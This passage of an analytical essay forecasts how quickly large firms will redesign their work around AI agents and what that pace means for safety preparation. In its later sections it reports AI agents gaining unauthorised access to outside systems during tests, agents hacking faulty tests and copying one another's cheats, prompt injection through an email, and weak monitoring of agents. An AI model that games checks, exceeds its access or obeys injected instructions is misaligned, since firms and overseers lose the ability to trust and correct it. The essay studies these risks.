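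The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation there, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

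If a large firm could match Anthropic and do everything twice as fast, a 30-month redesign would take 15 months. An insurer or telephone company is unlikely to do as well, so 18 to 24 months is a reasonable guess for a typical large firm. Nine months is plausible for a firm with one owner, one site and a process made up mostly of checkable steps.

### What could slow an attempt down or sink it

Unions will probably matter less in the United States than they did at Pacific Bell. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers now belong to one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But unions remain strong in some of the industries with the largest processes to redesign, including telecommunications and airlines. In many European countries, employers must also consult staff representatives before changing employees' jobs.

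Approvals will affect nearly every company. At the pump maker, somebody has to decide how much the agent may spend, which suppliers it may use and who answers for its mistakes. Finance, legal and security staff may each have to agree. An agent can draft the documents for all three in an afternoon, but the managers still have to accept the risk. If each approval takes two months and has to wait for the one before, approvals take up six months of an 18-month project.

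Managers have some reason to be cautious. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but an agent that places orders or settles claims can do much more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. A firm that remains liable for an agent's errors will want people to check more of the agent's work, which takes up some of the time the agent saves.

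Data is the last technical obstacle. An agent that can operate old systems doesn't need a new database, but it needs the old records to be right. If the loading dock counts deliveries in boxes and purchasing counts orders in units, the agent will find mismatches that don't exist. An employee with ten years at the firm knows to multiply the boxes by 12. Somebody has to write that down, though people at the firm may never have recognized it as a rule.

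These obstacles affect p as well as d. A firm whose approvals never arrive, or whose staff won't use the new process, has failed even if the agent works. But better models remove one reason for failure, and cheap trials let firms choose processes that suit agents. These effects may roughly cancel out, so 0.3 to 0.5 still seems a sensible range for p. A higher estimate would require evidence that agents change how people respond to losing authority or learning a new job, and there is little such evidence yet.

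### How many firms will start each year?

Twenty percent a year is close to the rate at which companies adopted the reengineering label in the 1990s. Three years after Hammer's article, 67% of companies in Bain's survey reported using reengineering. But many of them had changed little, so the share that started a real redesign each year was surely lower.

The start date matters as much as the rate. If the count begins in January 2026, the model predicts that 10% of firms will have started by the middle of that year. That is close to the 11% of S&P 500 companies that had deeply integrated AI in their processes by 2025. McKinsey's looser figure of 28% would fit a start in January 2025, which would make every date in the forecast a year earlier. The stricter figure seems safer, because agents could do little office work before 2026.

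Tyson Heaton, who leads work on AI at the Lean Enterprise Institute, expects the rush to reengineer to come later. In *The Reengineering Is Coming*, published by the institute, he predicts that in the next two to four years a "critical mass" of companies will admit that their spending on AI hasn't paid off, and that consultants will then sell them process reengineering under a new name. He sees the same pattern in electric motors, personal computers and enterprise systems. Firms put the new technology into old ways of working, gained little, and redesigned the work only after years of disappointment.

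Heaton blames leaders who have lost touch with the work, rather than the time it takes to learn a new technology. He thinks firms that understand their own processes will improve steadily and won't need a rescue. His institute teaches this approach, and his evidence includes the 95% and 70% failure figures, which are weak evidence. He also doesn't say how many organisations make a critical mass, so it would be hard to prove him wrong.

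Part of his forecast has come true early, because consultants and AI developers were selling redesign throughout 2026. Nobody knows how many clients have begun. If Heaton is right that most will wait until they are disappointed, and the 20% a year begin two years later, the table's five-year figures fall to its three-year figures. With 18-month attempts that work half the time, that means 15% instead of 46%.

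New firms could speed up the economy's reorganisation without changing these numbers. A start-up has no old process to abandon, so it can build around agents from its first day. But start-ups take years to grow large, and the model covers only firms that are already large.

### The case that diffusion is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They used "normal" to mean that people and institutions would decide how quickly AI spread, not that it was unimportant.

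They distinguish three stages that forecasts often treat as one: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into a product, and firms and workers change how they work to use it. The first stage can speed up enormously without much effect on the last. A model may learn to do a payables clerk's job in a few months, while the firm takes years to decide who is accountable for the payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons for the delay. Organisations change slowly, and safety matters most where the consequences are largest. They cited a widely adopted hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently. Such failures lead hospitals to test for longer. They also argued that developers need experience from real use to make a product reliable, as with self-driving cars, and can gather it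 only as fast as they can safely deploy the product.

They were also unimpressed by high figures for chatbot use. One survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but most used it so little that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI was already spreading quickly even in cautious fields, because a doctor or lawyer can consult a chatbot without waiting for their institution's approval. They also thought AI's spread through the economy mattered less than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. In their view, a few companies could automate their own AI research while most other firms hardly changed, and the resulting systems might be capable enough to overcome many of the usual delays.

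The first reply is right about adoption but barely addresses reorganisation. A doctor who consults a chatbot still works in the same clinic with the same appointments. The second reply is stronger. Neither computers nor electric motors helped to design their successors to this degree, so the record of past technologies could stop being a guide.

Later in 2025, several people from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology only until it could do nearly everything a person can, but they still disagreed about how soon to expect that.

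Events since then support each side on different points. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes the reorganisation of firms well, and it would lead one to expect McKinsey's finding that the share of firms with a profit effect hasn't grown since 2025. Their doubts about reliability have held up less well for tasks with checkable answers, although METR's tests of judgment give them some support. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

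The possibility that AI developers will speed up their own research has become much harder to dismiss. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI helped much. If each gain brings the next one sooner, she writes, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence. Still, the scenario is possible, and no forecast based on the 1990s can allow for it.

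### Which past, and whose forecasts?

The forecast depends heavily on its reference class, the set of past cases it starts from. The share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose by less than four percentage points a year between 1905 and 1926, a fifth of the rate the model assumes. Chatbot use among American employees rose from almost nothing to half in about four years.

Chatbots, reengineering and electrification each fit a different stage. Chatbots are the natural comparison for adoption, because an employee can start using one without anyone else's agreement. Electrification resembles a full reorganisation, though mills also had to wait for power lines to reach them. Reengineering lies between the two and is the closest match for a first redesign, because it involved large firms that already had computers and were trying to change work that crossed departments.

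Forecasters' recent record might seem to support predicting a faster pace. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

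The leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's results don't carry over directly to the reorganisation of firms. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he concludes that they were right. Forecasts of use were too low, as were forecasts of capability. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the share was 5.7%. But executives, judging by McKinsey's surveys, have tended to overestimate how soon use would change their organisations.

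Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about people with good records on AI. They did well on technical progress by extending trend lines, but much worse on politics, economics and culture, which will increasingly shape what happens. Among company leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades that prediction as missed. The ledger's overall score means little, because it had settled only five predictions by September and it selects high-profile ones.

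It is sensible to expect agents to be more capable and more widely used than forecasters predict, but to be slower to raise expectations about changes to jobs and lines of authority. The forecast below therefore predicts early adoption, but for redesign it uses the model's full range rather than its fastest case.

### The forecast

These dates are for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. "Leading" means the fastest tenth of them, and "typical" means the date by which half have got there. For the redesign ranges, the model starts counting in January 2026. Each range should have about a 70% chance of being right, which is a judgment rather than a calculation.

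| Stage | What counts | Leading firms | Typical firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Agents past the pilot in at least one function | By 2025 | 2027–2028 |
| First redesign | One process that crosses departments, rebuilt around agents, working at every intended site and delivering the expected benefit | 2027–2030 | 2030–2035 |
| Firm-wide reorganisation | Most main processes rebuilt in this way | 2031–2036 | 2036–2045, and many never |

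The adoption dates are based on McKinsey's surveys, in which the share of these companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in the year to mid-2026. Another rise of that size would bring the share above half in 2027.

In the model's fastest case, a tenth of firms have a first redesign after 20 months and half have one after four years. In its slowest case, a tenth have one after just over four years and half after nearly nine. Even if only 10% of firms started each year, the share with a first redesign would pass half in late 2033 in the middle case.

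Estimating how long firm-wide reorganisation takes also requires an assumption about how many processes a company can redesign at once. Suppose a company has ten main processes and can redesign three at a time, because the same managers and experienced staff have to take part in each. If an attempt takes 18 months and half of attempts succeed, each process takes three years on average, and all ten take about ten years. With nine-month attempts, all ten would take about five years. The range for leading firms is therefore about five to ten years. The typical firm starts about two and a half years later, and its range also allows for slower or less successful attempts. Some companies will close, merge or lose their customers to newer firms before they finish reorganising.

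Several measurements would be good reasons to change these dates:

- By mid-2028 the model has half of large firms started on a redesign. If fewer than a third tell McKinsey they have fundamentally redesigned workflows, the later dates are more likely. A share above 60%, with a matching rise in those reporting a profit effect, would favour the earlier ones.
- One large, long-established company that rebuilt a process at all its sites in less than a year, and published its costs and error rates from before and after, would be strong evidence for the nine-month case. A trial at a single site would not, since Pacific Bell had one of those after nine months.
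- If agents' judgment catches up with their coding, so that METR's staff begin to use tests that models design, agents could take over more of the exceptions that still need people.
- Google's next report could show whether its 88% is falling. If most code changes soon need nobody, but research at the company still isn't much faster, the delay lies somewhere other than the agents.
- If companies cancelled as many agent projects by the end of 2027 as Gartner expects, and few of them tried again within a year, the model's assumption that failures restart at once would be badly wrong, and the typical firm's first redesign would move towards 2035 or beyond.

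## What does the pace imply for safety preparation?

Slow reorganisation would give the typical large firm and its regulators several years to learn how to control AI agents before those agents run important processes. If the forecast is right, typical firms will get a first redesign working three to five years after the leading ones. But leading firms have a year or two at best, and AI developers already rely on agents for much of their own work. The extra time also helps only if it is used to prepare. CIGNA was better at redesign than most companies in the 1990s, and still opened a site without some of its financial controls.

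### The case for using the delay

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society should put more effort into adapting to AI. Adaptation here means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing what developers build or who can get it. Restricting the technology gets harder as it gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

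Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence). It can also reduce the damage after a break-in, for instance by keeping false documents among the real ones (remedy).

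In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its arrival in models that anyone can run. During this time, often only a couple of years, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, they can help power and water companies improve their security or plan how to recover from a large attack.

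Neither argument depends on how fast firms reorganise. Slow reorganisation adds a separate delay, because a capable agent may be on sale for years before a typical company trusts it with payments or insurance claims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for calm partly because of this delay, during which auditors, insurers and regulators can learn from early adopters' mistakes.

The second delay protects people only from agents that firms deploy. A criminal with a capable model can attack the pump maker even if the pump maker doesn't use AI. Slow change then leaves the firm exposed, because improving security also requires reorganisation. The firm has to change who may open which files, give people new duties and train everyone. If that takes as long as Pacific Bell's new order process did, the firm will finish after Toner's buffer has run out. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the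 changes too hard. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control.

### AI developers have no delay to use

An AI developer can put its most capable agents to work before anyone outside the company has used them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year.

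Even early warnings may come late. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to warn that AI is automating its research to a risky degree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is of limited use as a warning if evaluators can't tell, months later, whether models have crossed it.

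The rules for agents inside a laboratory are also contested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks and that a framework the company wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the first was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility of the second. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report on its own risks, also lists an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Few companies know more about controlling agents than Anthropic, so others should expect lapses too.

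This objection rules out any plan that relies on slow adoption to contain the most powerful systems. It is much weaker against the case for giving insurers and manufacturers time, because their agents will mostly be models that developers have already tested and released.

### A few firms can harm many others

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The hack did not depend on how far Hugging Face had reorganised its own work around agents.

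Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

Anthropic took a long time to find all four. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three, which it disclosed on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious.

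These models ran without the released versions' security safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so an ordinary office agent would be less likely to break into anything. But any company can get a network setting wrong. The delay in noticing matters just as much, because if a developer with unusually complete records took about seven months to notice an intrusion by its own model, a manufacturer may never notice one.

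Firms that run other companies' processes could also spread harm without any hacking. Suppose a contractor pays the invoices of 300 firms and rebuilds that work around agents. If the agents misread a common invoice format, all 300 firms pay the wrong amounts, including those whose managers decided not to use AI. Something like this happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

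The share of firms that have reorganised is therefore a poor measure of exposure. Regulators would learn more from the share of payments, claims or patients that agents handle, wherever the work takes place.

### Staff don't wait for permission

Employees were using chatbots at work long before most firms had a policy on them, and some of that use has caused trouble. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

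A personal agent can do more than a chatbot because it can act. Suppose a clerk at the pump maker connects her own agent to her work email to help with suppliers' questions. Any survey of companies would count the pump maker as having no agents, yet her agent can read price lists and promise payment dates. It may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email (prompt injection). If something goes wrong, the firm's records will show only that the clerk sent a message.

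The agent can do only what the clerk can do, which limits the damage. If she can't change a supplier's bank details, neither can her agent. Personal agents are therefore a greater danger to confidential information than to the company's money. They also mean that, years before its first redesign, a firm has to make its first decision about agents: which accounts employees may connect to them.

### What reengineering did to controls

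Companies have long guarded against mistakes and theft by separating the people who do the work from those who check it. Hammer wanted to end much of that separation by building control into the process. He told teams to ask whether each signature was a control or a decision, and what would happen if a manager saw only the requests above $500, or none.

One of his cases, a manufacturer, shows what a built-in control can look like. Cheap, routine items made up about 35% of its orders, and processing an order often cost more than the goods. The company let its departments buy these items directly from approved suppliers with a bank credit card, then compared the card transactions with its own accounts at the end of each month. This replaced a check before the purchase, which auditors call a preventive control, with a check afterwards, a detective control. Checking afterwards is sensible when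 mistakes are small and the company can correct them, but it would be reckless for a payment that nobody can get back.

The accounting profession also recommended building controls into operations instead of adding them on top. This advice appeared in *Internal Control*, a framework published in 1992 by COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies, and still used by many companies. But the framework kept the separation of duties, an old rule that the person who approves a payment should not also record it or handle the money. Reengineering strained that rule by having one case manager handle everything from start to finish, which was convenient for customers but made auditing harder. Sia and Neo's *Reengineering Effectiveness and the Redesign of Organizational Control* (1997), a case study of Singapore's tax authority, treated new controls as part of what makes a redesign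 work.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. He could hide his losses because he also ran the office that settled his trades. An internal audit had recommended separating the two jobs in 1994. Reengineering didn't cause the collapse, but it encouraged companies to combine jobs, and Barings shows why they should ask which ones to keep separate.

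Ford kept the important separation of duties, since neither the buyer nor the dock clerk could trigger a payment alone. But when it gave up supplier invoices, it lost an independent record from outside the company. If the clerk counted 200 seals when 180 had arrived, there would be no invoice to check his count against.

CIGNA went further in its British operation, where one redesigned process went from seven authorisation steps to none, according to Caron and colleagues. Some of those steps probably only added delay, as at Hammer's companies. But CIGNA's new site in Scotland at first lacked some financial controls because the company had not carried over the experience of its earlier projects. Everyone can see a control that is a signature on a form. Once a company builds that control into a new process, the only people who know why it is there may be those who designed the process, and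 they may not work at the new site.

Agents make it easier to lose controls in this way, because a company can copy an agent to a new site in minutes, but only someone who knows the spending limits, the exceptions and the reasons for them can copy those too.

Hammer also described a bank that sold different kinds of credit through separate units, each of which could lend one customer the full $10 million limit without knowing what the others had lent. The same danger applies to agents working side by side. If the pump maker runs ten purchasing agents and lets each spend up to $5,000 a day, it has authorised $50,000 a day, probably without meaning to. It needs one running total that all ten agents share.

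### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents may also learn bad habits from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Most of them had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. A correct program would fail that test, and the only way to pass was to write code that returned the test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent therefore had to accept failure or report the fault.

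When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, marked accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats helped less than a manager might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every program and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly every copy of the cheat in the agents' records was labeled "rejected", but 34% of the agents who had a copy still went on to cheat. The rejected work had stayed on file as an example of how to pass the test.

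Telling agents that code passing the tests counts as accepted was enough to start the cheating without any example. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised the share who cheated to 30% within a few rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. Warnings were far less effective once a test had accepted the cheat. In teams, 82% still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

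The results don't apply to every model or every kind of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival did. The cheating also didn't always persist. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's written notes, 39% cheated, little more than the 32% among agents whose record had never included a cheat.

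Offices have plenty of faulty checks. Suppose the pump maker's system refuses any delivery whose count differs from the order, and the dock counts seals in boxes while purchasing counts them singly. An agent can't pass that check honestly. It could report the problem or alter the count. If it alters the count and the payment goes through, other agents that use the same records have a successful example to copy. No experiment has yet shown this happening with invoices, but the company could address it with little effort by repairing the check, giving agents a way to report such problems, and removing altered entries from the records that other agents read.

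### The state of oversight

METR has made the best-documented attempt to check a developer's own assurances. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its staff did not intend. It relied partly on controls like those used in auditing. Some monitoring examines agents' activity afterwards, while isolated test environments and code reviews are meant to prevent harm.

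Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. This should worry anyone planning for 2028, because the models are improving quickly. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

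The review was modest. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it asked for no redactions. Access has improved since. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also sells AI projects to companies, so it is familiar with how firms use agents but is less obviously independent when judging the companies whose models it installs.

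Companies that buy agents have much less safety information and guidance to rely on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most developers of agents share little information about safety. General standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describe how a company should manage its AI systems, but they don't specify whether the pump maker's agent should be able to approve a new supplier.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect before most firms had started to reorganise around AI, but after developers had begun using it themselves.

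The Act's main duties for firms that use the models depend on what they use them for. An agent that decides on life insurance applications, as Mutual Benefit's case managers did, would probably count as high-risk, while one that orders rubber seals would not. The insurer would have to assign competent people to oversee its agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance and credit.

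### What to prepare, and by when

AI developers and leading firms need controls now. Developers should apply to their own agents at least the rules they would want a customer to follow, and keep complete records that outsiders can inspect. Anthropic found its fourth incident by gathering records for METR. Leading firms, some of which may have a redesigned process working in 2027, can start by listing every agent in use, including those staff brought in themselves, and what each can spend, change or send. Then they can require a person's approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as adding a supplier or changing its bank details, and check the rest afterwards. If a firm requires approval for everything, its managers will soon approve requests without reading them.

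Typical firms have until about 2030, and some of the most useful preparation requires no agents at all:

1. Write down what each check in the current process is for, before anyone removes it. The pump maker's clerks know which approvals catch errors and which only cause delay, so the firm should ask them before it makes any layoffs.
2. Keep apart the jobs that should stay apart. If an agent places the orders, something other than that agent should confirm the deliveries.
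3. Measure the error rate of the old process. Most of Pacific Bell's pilot regions hadn't, so they couldn't show whether their new process made fewer mistakes.
4. Run the new process alongside the old one, as Davenport and Short advised, until there is enough evidence to switch.

Collecting the evidence can take a while. Suppose the clerks get one payment in 200 wrong. If the firm checks 100 of the agent's payments, an agent that makes errors as often as the clerks has a 61% chance of making none. The firm would have to check about 600 payments without finding an error to be 95% confident that the agent is more accurate. The pump maker might do that in a few weeks, while a legal team with 40 unusual contracts a year would need 15 years. When cases are this infrequent, a person will have to keep checking every one, however good the agent seems.

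Regulators can use the interval to learn from the leading firms. They could require firms to report serious failures by agents, with details that other companies can use. One long-standing model is the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for American pilots and air traffic controllers. Statistical agencies could ask whether a firm lets agents spend money or change records without approval, which would reveal more about risk than asking whether it used AI in the past two weeks.

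Sweeping restrictions on who may have AI would be harder to justify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to the enormous cost of controlling nuclear weapons, even though they depend on a scarce material. Toner instead favours modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a time before anyone publishes equivalents, which would give people more time for security work.

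New legislation is too slow for the leading firms. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law took effect in stages from August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due more than five years after the proposal, even before they were postponed. Meanwhile, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original text did not cover. A law proposed in early 2027 that moved at the same pace would bind firms in 2032 or 2033. Typical firms are likely to complete a first redesign around that time, but it is years too late for the leading firms, so regulators will have to use the powers they already have for those firms.
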